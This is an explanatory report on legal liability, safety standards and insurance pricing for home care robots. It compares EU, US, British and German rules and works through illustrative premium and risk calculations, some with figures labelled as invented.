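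Suppose a care home buys two robots with the same body and software. One maker sells its robot for tidying and company, and the other sells its robot to treat agitation in dementia, in a class that requires assessment by a notified body. From August 2028 the AI Act will apply directly to the therapeutic robot, and the care home will have to assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The home may have no equivalent duties for the tidying robot, because the requirements that the Commission must copy into machinery law apply to makers. Joan would have no such duties for either robot, because the AI Act's duties on users don't cover private use.

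A single robot can also fall into both the machinery and medical categories. The law firm Sidley suggests in *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption* that a surgical robot's AI for arm movement and collision avoidance may count as machinery, while its AI for analysing images counts as medical. A care robot that carries trays and assesses wounds would raise the same problem.

The AI Act still applies to parts of the robot after machinery moves to Section B. Its general rules cover conversation software that performs no safety function, including the ban on exploiting someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. If the robot infers Peter's mood from his face or voice, that function can itself be high-risk, because emotion recognition is on a separate list of high-risk uses.

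| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, replacing the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk AI duties for listed uses, including emotion recognition |
| 11 December 2027 | Most of the Cyber Resilience Act, including its support period for security updates |
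| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI duties for medical devices; matching requirements for machinery |
| 1 August 2030 | New Toy Safety Regulation |

A robot first supplied on 24 December 2026 would come under the new liability rules and the old machinery directive. High-risk AI also has a grace period. According to the law firm Cooley, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Frequent software updates may shorten that period.

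### Whether the maker must be able to pay

Article 10(16) of the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to have "sufficient financial coverage" for their potential product liability, in proportion to the device's risk class and type and the company's size. It sets no minimum sum and doesn't require insurance, so a large company might rely on its own reserves.

The duty to hold cover is weaker than it sounds, because the Medical Device Regulation doesn't expressly require cover to extend to every country where the device is sold. Before the regulation existed, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and it collapsed in 2010. Its liability policy covered only harm in France. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German patient could not use the EU treaty's general ban on nationality discrimination to get round that limit.

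Machinery law has no equivalent for makers. The European Union's Machinery Regulation does require notified bodies, the organisations that inspect robots, to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on their liability. If Joan's robot is machinery and its maker goes bankrupt, Peter could win his claim and still collect nothing from the maker.

### What the technical standards test

Standards turn broad legal requirements into engineering ones. They are voluntary, but if a maker follows a standard the EU has formally recognised, its robot is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

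ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the main safety standard for care robots. The 2014 edition covers mobile servants, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed that converts into a wheelchair, was among the first products certified to the standard. To meet the standard, a manufacturer works through a list of hazards, reduces each by design, safeguards or instructions, and verifies the result by measurement, practical trials or inspection of the design.

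The next edition of ISO 13482 will cover a wider range of service robots, in both personal and commercial use, but not medical applications. ISO's 2024 draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has clauses on batteries, navigation, collisions, instability while carrying loads, "autonomous decisions and actions" and mental stress. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but had not published it as of June 2026. A certificate that reads only "ISO 13482" therefore probably refers to the 2014 requirements, which were written before anyone sold a humanoid that runs on a language model.

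There is also no dedicated standard for robots that walk around the home. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines that, like humanoids, need active control to stay upright. But it applies only to workplaces closed to the public, and it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for household robots. It also excludes robots whose travel is entirely under human control, such as by remote operation. The text was a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a technology company in the working group, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication before mid-2028 looks unlikely.

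### The position in the United States

No American agency has to approve an ordinary home robot before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has no mandatory standard for such robots, but it can seek a recall. A company must notify the commission within 24 hours of learning that a defect could create a substantial hazard. UL 3300, a voluntary standard from UL Standards & Engagement, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It addresses dangers such as fire, electric shock and moving parts, and a maker can pay a laboratory to certify that its robot meets the standard.

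The Food and Drug Administration becomes the regulator if the maker intends the robot to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. PARO, the robotic seal, has been a class II medical device in the United States since 2009, and powered patient lifts are also regulated as devices. Depending on the class, a maker may only have to register the device, or may have to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, or obtain full approval. As in the EU, the wording of an advertisement can change which regulator is responsible. Unlike EU law, US federal device law has no general requirement for financial cover.

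### Dependence and months alone with the robot

The Machinery Regulation mentions psychological stress twice. Makers must minimise the stress on the operator, and they must adapt protection against moving parts to the stress of interacting with the machine. These requirements could cover Peter's fright when the robot turns towards him, but they don't fit dependence, because someone who depends on a companion robot may feel little stress until the robot is gone. The ISO draft's clause on mental stress appears to have the same limitation.

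Long unsupervised use is another gap. The draft standard has a clause on durability, but a robot's joints can stay in good order for a year while Peter gradually stops asking Joan for help or learns to ignore the robot's warnings. None of these standards appears to require a trial lasting months with a person who has dementia, and UL 3300 certification is no substitute for one.

Medical device law comes closest to addressing attachment, because the maker must weigh side effects against benefits and collect evidence after sale, but that evidence depends on what the maker decides to measure. The EU's general product safety law can cover mental health, but it prescribes no test for attachment. New York requires companion AI systems to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Peter might forget the reminder within minutes, and an insurer can't use it to measure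 how attached he has become.

### How compliance affects claims and cover

Only some breaches help Peter. A risk assessment that never considered someone stepping backwards into the robot supports his claim for the broken hip, but a missing postal address on the label doesn't. Whether the robot is classed as machinery or a medical device matters even more for his undetected fall at two in the morning. Machinery law covers dangers from the machine, so an alarm that fails to sound may not breach it. A medical device must perform as its maker intended, which gives Peter a much better chance of invoking the presumption of defect.

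Complying with safety rules is not a general defence to liability in the EU. Sidley notes that AI in a surgical robot could face a strict liability claim even if it complied with device law and the AI Act. The maker is not liable if the legal requirements caused the defect, but that will be rare. In the United States, breaking a safety statute can establish carelessness in many states, while following a voluntary standard is only evidence of care. The main exception is a medical device with full federal approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that such approval blocks most state-law claims over the device's safety.

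The Machinery Regulation requires robots with self-evolving behaviour to record the decisions of their safety software. These records need to be kept for only a year, and "exclusively" so that authorities can check conformity. Peter has three years to sue, so the records may be gone by the time he does. An insurer that wants them after an accident should secure access and a longer retention period by contract, subject to privacy law.

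An underwriter will probably refuse a robot that has no declaration of conformity, since selling it in the EU may be illegal. The declaration is weak evidence that the robot complies, because the maker usually writes it. The technical file is more informative, but the maker has to show it only to the authorities, so the insurer has to make access to it a condition of cover.

| Document | What the insurer should check |
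|---|---|
| Intended-purpose statement, manual and advertisements | Whether they agree, and whether any claim makes the robot a medical device |
| EU declaration of conformity | Which laws it lists, and the reasons for treating the robot as an appliance or machinery |
| Notified-body certificate, if the law requires one | Whether it covers the whole robot or only its safety software |
| Risk assessment | Falls, frail users, dementia, remote operation and loss of connection |
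| ISO 13482 or UL 3300 test report | Edition, exclusions, and the hardware and software versions tested |
| Update history and release procedure | Whether the maker repeats safety tests before each release |
| Log specification and access agreement | What the robot records, for how long, and who can obtain it after an accident |
| Clinical evaluation and post-sale monitoring reports, for medical devices | Whether the patients resembled the people who will use the robot |
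| Results of long home trials | Missed alarms, near misses, and signs of distress or dependence |
| Complaints, incident reports and recalls | Injuries per robot in use, and how quickly the maker responded |
| Proof of the maker's liability cover | Limit, countries covered, exclusions and expiry date |

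## Choosing who pays first: lessons from automated vehicles

Peter could have a good claim over his broken hip and still wait years for the money while the maker's experts dispute the motion log. People hit by cars had this problem long before automated vehicles. Most countries dealt with it by making drivers or owners buy liability insurance, so that a solvent company could pay. Britain and Germany have extended this arrangement to automated vehicles. It is the obvious model for care robots, although much of it relies on things that exist on roads but not in homes.

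### Britain: the insurer pays and then recovers

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer of an automated vehicle is liable to the victim if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a British road or in another public place. The victim has to show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. The Act covers death, injury and damage to property other than the vehicle and things in the insured person's care. It caps only property claims. The legal scholar James Goudkamp says the rule took effect in April 2021 and doesn't extend to Northern Ireland.

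The person in the driving seat can claim too. Ordinary motor liability insurance pays the people a driver injures, not the driver, so someone hurt by their own self-driving car would otherwise have to sue its maker. They lose this protection only if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it shouldn't have. Compulsory motor insurance normally need not cover employees injured at work, but the law firm Browne Jacobson points out that this exemption doesn't apply to automated vehicles. A similar rule for robots would protect the aide who comes to Joan's house.

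Software is the main exception. A policy can exclude cover for an insured person's injury if it resulted directly from prohibited software changes that he made or knew about, or from a missing update that he knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay outsiders, but it can then recover the money from the insured person responsible, as far as the policy allows. If the same rule applied to robots and Joan ignored a critical update, the insurer would compensate the injured aide and could then recover the money from Joan. If the policy also insured Peter and he was the one hurt, the insurer would probably have to pay him, since he could hardly have known that the update mattered.

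After settling with the victim, the insurer can claim from anyone else who was liable to him, such as the manufacturer. If it recovers more than it paid, the victim gets the difference. The manufacturer owes the insurer only what it owed the victim, so a British manufacturer's defence that the defect was absent at the time of supply works equally well against the insurer. Peter would benefit greatly from leaving the dispute to a company with lawyers and engineers, but whenever that company lost, owners would pay through their premiums. An insurer in Germany would be better placed, because the new EU product liability directive lets an insurer that has paid a victim take over his claim.

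### What the 2024 Act adds

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* keeps the rule that the insurer pays first but changes which vehicles it applies to. At present the transport secretary lists vehicles that can safely drive themselves. The new Act replaces the list with authorisation, and a car will count as driving itself whenever an authorised feature is engaged. Each authorised vehicle will have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives, and licensed operators will oversee journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that users are immune from criminal liability for how the vehicle drives itself, while insurers still pay civil claims under the 2018 Act.

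The new Act also provides for the responsible companies to share information with insurers, according to Kennedys' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024). Herbert Smith Freehills had criticised the 2018 Act for not covering the recording and sharing of vehicle data, which insurers need to recover money from a manufacturer.

Most of these changes are not yet in force. The permit scheme for automated taxis and buses took effect on 15 May 2026, and from 7 January 2027 sellers may use words such as "driverless" only for listed or authorised vehicles (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. London's first robotaxi service, from Uber and the British company Wayve, began in September 2026 with a driver in each car. According to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026), the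 cars have private hire licences, which require a human driver, and nobody had yet used the driverless permit route. The rule that the insurer pays first has therefore probably been used rarely or never, so nobody can yet measure how fast insurers pay or how often they recover the money.

### Germany and the United States

German law makes the keeper of a vehicle, roughly the person or company that runs it and pays its costs, strictly liable for injuries its operation causes. The victim doesn't need to prove whether a person or software was driving. The keeper must carry insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. The keeper's main defence is that the injury was caused by an event nobody could have guarded against, such as a natural disaster. If an automated driving function caused the accident, the cap on the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries rises from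 €5 million to €10 million.

In *Liability and Safety*, Trüstedt argues against moving this liability to manufacturers. He is head of global property and casualty insurance at Allianz, so he is defending a product his company sells, but his reasoning fits Peter's case well. An accident victim can easily show that a vehicle was operating when it hit him, and should not have to investigate its software before he gets paid. The insurer can pay him first, then investigate and claim from the software's maker. Trüstedt also wants manufacturers, regulators and insurers to run a joint European database of accidents in autonomous mode.

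Since 2021, German law has required the keeper of a driverless vehicle to provide a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve a manoeuvre it proposes when it gets stuck. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor's liability. The closest equivalent for a care robot is the maker's remote operator, but no comparable law requires anyone to insure that person.

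American states mostly regulate how much insurance autonomous vehicles must carry and leave fault and defects to ordinary law. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that 38 states set such requirements. Arkansas has the lowest minimum, $750,000, and California the highest, $5 million. For injuries caused by an ordinary driver, California requires only $60,000 per accident. A high minimum makes it more likely that victims will be paid, but only if they first win their claims.

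### How insurers price and sell vehicle cover

Lemonade, an American insurer, charges Tesla drivers about 50 percent less per mile when Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is engaged, according to PYMNTS. Suppose a driver pays 8 cents for an ordinary mile and drives 1,000 miles in a month, 600 of them with the software on. Leaving aside any fixed charge, she pays $32 for the 400 miles she drives herself and $24 for the other 600, a total of $56 instead of $80. To apply the discount, the insurer depends on data from the car that reliably shows when the software was on.

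Lemonade's discount is weaker evidence about autonomy than it looks. Tesla has sold the software to private owners as a system that a driver must supervise, so Lemonade is pricing the software and an attentive driver together. Some of the discount may also reflect which roads people choose to use the software on, or Lemonade's wish to attract Tesla owners.

Waymo's driverless robotaxis need a different kind of insurance because one company operates the whole fleet. Browning (2026) reports in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* that Allianz Partners will work with Waymo on motor fleet, general liability and product liability insurance, claims handling, safety research and vehicle recovery. The work starts in Germany, where Waymo plans a commercial launch in Munich at the end of 2027. Arranging the motor and liability insurance together should reduce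 disputes between a motor insurer that blames the software and a product insurer that blames the way the fleet was operated. Joan's home insurer and her robot's maker have no such arrangement.

### What Waymo's claims and crash records show

The reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has worked with Waymo on two studies comparing liability claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. The companies counted claims by other people for injury or property damage and divided them by miles driven. The human baseline came from private cars insured in the same postal areas. The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. It found no injury claims against Waymo, and 0.78 property claims per million miles compared with 3.26 for human drivers.

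The second study, which Waymo (2024) announced in December 2024, added Los Angeles and Austin and covered 25.3 million miles. Its baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of human driving. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than this baseline. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports the counts as nine property claims and two injury claims. Compared with recent car models that have driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

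Waymo had only two injury claims, while the human rate implies about 25 over the same distance. If chance variation in Waymo's count is the only source of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 71 to 99 percent, and even 71 percent would be impressive. But the human baseline is less certain than the 200 billion miles suggest. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticised the first study for relying on estimates of how far insured people drive each year, and the second probably has the same weakness. Injury claims can also arrive years after an accident, and a count of claims doesn't show how much each one costs.

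An independent comparison found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, covers crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, then judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Of the remaining 736 crashes, 22 percent met that standard. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate per mile was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4 percent higher.

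Waymo's own comparison has since reached 271 million miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. The studies agree well enough that Waymo's cars very likely injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the areas where they operate. The studies cover only Waymo's cars because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

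Pricing the next city or software version is harder. Actuaries deal with thin data by giving a group's own record a credibility weight, Z, between 0 and 1:

estimated rate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × average for similar groups

Jang applied an extended version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles and got city weights of 0.12 to 0.46, so even the best-documented city's own record counted for less than half of its estimate. Standard methods also assume that the risk stays fairly stable, but each software release can change it abruptly. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, a trade association of American mutual insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members rate automated miles differently. Lemonade evidently decided to do so without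 waiting for such data.

Fewer injuries may not mean lower payouts. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports a leading underwriter's warning that American courts could keep robotaxi losses high. A "nuclear verdict" is a very large jury award, often defined as more than $10 million. If injury claims fall by 92 percent, the average payment has to reach 12.5 times its earlier level before the total cost is as high as it was. Ordinary claims seem unlikely to rise that much, but one extreme award can raise the average that far. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, roughly the cost of 4,000 hip fractures at $60,000 each. About $200 million of the award was punitive damages, which some states don't let insurers pay. Jurors may feel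 at least as strongly about a company whose robot injures a person with dementia at home.

### Where the comparison with homes fails

Car insurance was already compulsory before cars had self-driving software, so British and German lawmakers only needed to extend existing policies. Home liability cover is usually voluntary, so there may be no insurer to pay first. Joan has an insurer but hasn't told it about the robot.

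Care robots also differ from cars in having no public register. The police or a victim can use a number plate to trace a car's owner and insurer, and the authorities can use it to find uninsured vehicles. For care robots, the maker's customer accounts could serve as the beginning of a register. Registering something people keep at home is possible, since the German state of Lower Saxony requires owners to register and insure any dog more than six months old. Enforcement would be harder for a robot that never leaves the home.

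Crash statistics for road vehicles are imperfect. US federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes involving ordinary drivers go unreported. There is almost no equivalent data for robots. A regulator would need to collect incident reports and hours of use, and to know how often people similar to the robots' users fall without a robot in the house. Britain's draft safety principles compare an automated vehicle with a careful and competent human driver, but nobody has set an equivalent standard for robots based on a careful and competent carer.

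Cars mostly injure people outside the owner's household, but Peter lives with the robot. Home liability cover usually excludes household members, which would leave him unpaid and distort the evidence about the robot's safety. If a model injured 100 people, 90 of them members of the owner's household, a study built like Swiss Re's would count at most ten claims and make the robot look ten times safer than it was. Insurers have a reason for the exclusion, since a couple who stand to gain from a claim may be the only witnesses. Motion logs can reduce that problem, and the British Act shows that a legislature can require an insurer to pay someone inside the insured group.

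Control is also more complicated in a home. Under the 2018 Act, a vehicle is driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. A robot law with the same definition would leave out any session that a company operator had to supervise, as well as the ten minutes when Claire was using the headset. Lewis Silkin (2024), a law firm, notes that a vehicle's user can become liable when the vehicle prompts them to take over and the handover period ends. A robot that sends Claire an alert while she is in a meeting would raise the same question about liability. The German rule suits care robots better, because the payment doesn't depend on who or what was in control.

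Neither country's rule would help with Peter's fall at two in the morning. The robot didn't cause the fall, and sitting silent on its charger is probably not the kind of operation that makes a keeper liable. Motor law has little reason to cover machines that harm people by doing nothing. For a care robot, a rule that the insurer pays first would have to include missed alarms expressly and limit the payment to the extra harm caused by the delay.

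### The European Parliament's two proposals

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for certain categories of robots, paid for by producers or owners. It also suggested a fund to compensate victims when there was no insurance, and a register linking each robot to its fund. Makers, owners and users who contributed to the fund might have had their liability limited in return. Most controversially, the resolution raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", legally responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018. A robot has no money unless someone gives it some, so compensation would still have had to come from the insurance or the fund.

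The Parliament's second proposal, in October 2020, dropped electronic personhood and came with a draft regulation. Anyone operating a high-risk AI system would have been strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury, and would have had to insure that liability. "Operator" included both the person who used and benefited from the system and the company that continuously controlled its features and supplied essential support. If the list of high-risk systems had included care robots, Joan and the maker would both have needed insurance. For other AI, operators could have avoided liability by proving they had taken proper care. The Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme.

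Neither resolution bound the Commission. Its proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, did not include strict liability or compulsory insurance and left both for a later review.

### Four choices for care robots

| Choice | Who pays for it | What Peter must prove about his hip | If the maker is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cover | Whoever decides to buy it | Usually a defect or carelessness, and that a policy covers the claim | He may get nothing |
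| Owner's insurer pays first | Owners, through premiums | That the robot caused the injury | The insurer pays but can't recover from the maker |
| Compulsory maker's cover | Makers, and so buyers | A defect or carelessness | The insurer pays up to the policy limit, if the law allows a direct claim |
| Compensation fund | Makers, owners or taxpayers | Usually only that the robot caused the injury | The fund pays |

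Insurance is voluntary today for most home robots. This lets insurers try different products without being forced to price a risk they barely understand. According to PYMNTS, the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire planned to start selling AI robot insurance in November 2026, covering repairs and injury to third parties. But the person who decides whether to buy insurance is often not the person at risk. An owner may save the premium and leave someone the robot injures with no policy to claim on.

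Making the owner's insurer pay first would help Peter most after a collision, as long as the law overrode the household exclusion. It would also be the hardest choice to enforce, since every household would have to buy cover and someone would have to check that it had. Home insurers would have to recover their payouts from foreign manufacturers, and the sums may not justify the legal costs. Joan would pay for the risk of software that she can't inspect or change, and a couple on a small pension might give up a useful robot because of the premium.

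Requiring makers to carry insurance avoids most of the enforcement problem, because there are far fewer makers than homes and authorities could check the policy before a model goes on sale. A single insurer would also see accidents from thousands of robots and could notice a bad update. But one mistake can exhaust the policy. If an update injures 500 people at $60,000 each, the claims come to $30 million, and a $10 million limit would cover only a third of each claim. Young companies may struggle to buy higher limits, which would give insurers influence over who can enter the market. The policy also has to cover every country where the robot is sold and claims that arrive after the company has closed, or victims could be left in the same position as the German breast implant patient.

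A legislature could make the maker's insurer pay first once someone proves that the robot caused the injury. This looks like the best fit while so few robots are in homes, because it relies on the party that is easiest to find and doesn't require Peter to prove a defect. Makers would object, with some justification, that they would be paying for accidents in which a robot with no defect was merely present, such as when someone trips over it while it is parked. The law could reduce the payment when the victim or another user was at fault, but that would be hard to apply to Peter, who has dementia.

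Compensation funds take several forms. British motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. The United States compensates people for certain vaccine injuries from a small tax on each dose. New Zealand has a public scheme that covers accidental injuries in general. It would pay for treating Peter's hip whether or not the robot was defective, and in exchange he would mostly lose the right to sue for compensation.

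A fund only for care robots would be too small at present. The International Federation of Robotics counted 536 care robots sold for home use in 2024. A $100 levy on each would raise $53,600, which would not cover one hip fracture costing $60,000. A flat levy would also charge the maker of a furry robotic seal as much as the maker of a humanoid, and careful companies would subsidise careless ones. These objections weaken if the fund pays only when a maker is uninsured or bankrupt, and if the levy rises with the robot's risk. Until sales grow, the government or the insurance industry would still have to lend the fund the money for its first serious claim.

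## Estimating the risk and setting a price

The price of cover depends on how often care robots hurt people or break down, and on how much each incident costs. An insurer has almost no past claims from which to estimate these, so it has to use injury records that other organisations collected for other purposes, fill the gaps with assumptions, and check how much the price changes if those assumptions are wrong.

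### Injury records and what they leave out

The most relevant records are Japanese. *介護ロボットの安全利用に関する調査研究事業 報告書* (Mitsubishi Research Institute, 2021) reports survey replies from 639 care facilities that used robots. In the previous year, 29 of them had at least one robot-related accident that needed a medical visit, and 89 had near misses. Twenty-five of the 29 said how many accidents they had, for a total of 72.

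The institute did not publish how many robots the facilities had or how many hours the robots ran. The 592 facilities that answered the accident question averaged about 0.12 accidents each. If each had five robots, the rate would be 2.4 accidents per 100 robot-years (a robot-year is one robot in use for a year). If each had fifty, the rate would be 0.24, and the injury part of a premium would be a tenth as high. Most of the devices were also stationary bedside sensors. Many small accidents probably went unrecorded, since some staff said they occasionally knocked a transfer aid against a toilet door and didn't count that as a near miss.

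Another Japanese collection, テクノエイド協会's *都道府県等を通じて、情報収集した事故及びヒヤリハット情報*, contains 456 accidents and near misses with care equipment from April 2023 to March 2025. Forty involved monitoring systems for people who wander, often because the sensor missed someone leaving the bed or a carer forgot to switch it on. Only 37 of the 456 happened in home care, excluding journeys to and from day centres. The association wants to teach carers safe habits, so in principle it leaves out accidents that the product itself caused. An insurer that used these reports to estimate how often robots are defective would get far too low a figure.

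In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimates product injuries through the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). According to CPSC (2026), NEISS draws on roughly 70 of more than 5,000 hospital emergency departments and is weak at detecting rare and new hazards. If home robots sent 100 people to hospital in a year, the sample might include one or two of them. A replacement system should be fully working by early 2027.

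In *Modernization or Misstep?* (2026), Griffin of the Consumer Federation of America explains that a hospital coordinator reads the medical records and assigns product codes. If Peter's record mentions only the stairs, his fall counts as one of the 3.1 million injuries on stairs, ramps, landings and floors that the National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* lists for 2024. CPSC's *NEISS Data Highlights* gives rates per 100,000 people rather than per robot, so a rise could mean that robots have become more dangerous or that there are more of them.

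Workplace records provide better information on cost. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims. The median claim cost $532, but the mean was $7,718 because six workers with permanent total disability accounted for about half of the total cost. With three such claims instead of six, the mean would have been about a quarter lower, so the average remains uncertain even with twenty years of data from a large state. Falls, slips and trips made up 11 percent of claims but 30 percent of the cost, which is a concern for anyone insuring robots used around frail people.

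The Ohio figures are otherwise a poor match for Joan's house. About 87 percent of the claims involved robots fixed in place, only 12 claims came from health and social care, and workers' compensation generally doesn't pay for pain and suffering. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers 77 severe American accidents, 23 of them involving mobile robots. Those 23 mainly caused broken legs and feet, but the victims were workers, and an 82-year-old would probably recover less well.

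Trials at least record how many people took part. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies of stationary robots that help patients practise walking. According to *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, that review found about 17 adverse events per 100 people, most often skin, soft-tissue, muscle or joint problems. *Embodied robots in rehabilitation-oriented interventions for older adults* found that trials generally lasted only 4 to 12 weeks and that several did not report safety. In *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities*, a trial in three Japanese care units, nobody reported an adverse event caused by the robot, but a trial that small could easily miss a rare injury.

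The data on surgical robots are good enough that Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, could express reported events per procedure, much as the vehicle studies counted claims per mile. For a care robot, the equivalent of a procedure would be an hour of use, or ideally an hour within reach of a person. Makers could record these hours through their online services, and an insurer should ask for them first.

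### Working out a premium

For each type of loss, an insurer multiplies the frequency (claims per robot per year) by the severity (average cost of a claim). The sum of the results is the expected loss. The insurer then adds a risk margin, which pays for the capital it holds against bad years and for the chance that its estimates are too low. Finally, it divides by one minus the share of the premium that goes on commission, claims handling and other expenses:

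premium = (sum of frequency × severity + risk margin) ÷ (1 − expense share)

Suppose an insurer offers Joan a policy that covers all six kinds of loss, including injuries to Peter. All the figures below are invented.

| Loss | Claims per 1,000 robot-years | Average cost | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury caused by the robot | 2 | $60,000 | $120 |
| Minor injury | 20 | $1,500 | $30 |
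| Extra harm from a missed alarm | 2 | $22,000 | $44 |
| Damage to the robot | 50 | $3,000 | $150 |
| Damage to other property | 30 | $1,000 | $30 |
| Psychological harm | 1 | $8,000 | $8 |
| Privacy claim | 1 | $10,000 | $10 |
| Replacement care during repairs | 100 | $1,680 | $168 |
| Total | | | $560 |

The insurer adds a risk margin of 25 percent of the $560 expected loss, or $140. Expenses are 30 percent of the premium, so Joan pays ($560 + $140) ÷ 0.7 = $1,000 a year, which is 5 percent of what she paid for the robot.

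More than half of the premium covers damage to the robot and replacement care. Without that coverage, the premium would be about $430. If the policy paid for replacement care only after the first week of a two-week repair, the full premium would fall to $850. The most worrying assumption is the frequency of serious injury. The injury records don't rule out a rate of 6 per 1,000 robot-years instead of 2, which would raise the premium to about $1,430.

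### What a clean record proves

A maker may tell the insurer that its robots have never seriously injured anyone. If the chance of a serious injury is p per robot-year, the chance of seeing none in n robot-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n and smaller when p is higher, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95 percent upper bound on p.

After 5,000 robot-years without a serious injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is 6 per 10,000 robot-years. At $60,000 per injury, the expected loss is at most $36 per robot per year. That is well below the $120 in Joan's premium, so a record that long would justify a discount, but few makers are likely to have one. Even if all 536 home care robots in the robotics federation's 2024 count had run for a year without a serious injury, the bound would be 5.6 per 1,000, or $336 a year, nearly three times the $120 in the table.

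The calculation also assumes that the insurer hears about every serious injury. If it hears about only half, the bound doubles. Robots left unused in a cupboard don't count toward n. The insurer can also learn little about Peter's risk from 5,000 robot-years with healthy 50-year-olds.

Software updates are harder to deal with because, strictly, a new version has no record of its own. A sensible insurer would still give the earlier record most of its weight when an update leaves movement and alarms alone, such as one that only changes the robot's voice, and much less when it changes how the robot walks.

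### When one update causes 2,000 claims

Joan's premium treats accidents in different homes as unrelated. In a simpler case with the same assumption, an insurer covers 10,000 robots, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim in a year, and expects 100 claims. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies from year to year, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. In most years, the insurer receives between 80 and 120 claims.

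If there is also a 1 percent chance each year that a faulty update makes 2,000 robots claim, the expected number of claims rises only to about 120, but the standard deviation jumps to about 200. Even the standard deviation gives a poor picture of the risk, because the insurer has about 100 claims in 99 years out of 100 and about 2,100 in the other one. Five years without a bad update would happen 95 percent of the time, so a clean five-year record is little evidence that the risk is absent. A competitor that ignores the risk can charge a sixth less and look like the better underwriter for decades.

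Insurers call this accumulation. Madhok, an analyst at the Willis Research Network, writes that reinsurers are examining it for robots, and lists cloud outages, navigation errors and security flaws as other possible causes. These scenarios are still speculative, but machines in a fleet do share faults. Madhok notes that Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026 after reports that some had driven into closed freeway construction zones.

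An outage would probably cost less than a bad update. If each of the 10,000 households has two falls a year, about 14 falls will happen during a six-hour outage, and many of the people who fall will get up by themselves or have someone nearby.

Insuring 100 times as many robots shrinks the random variation in ordinary claims from 10 percent of the expected number to 1 percent, but a faulty update can still affect a fifth of the robots at once. Covering robots from several makers reduces that risk, unless the makers all rent the same AI model or cloud service.

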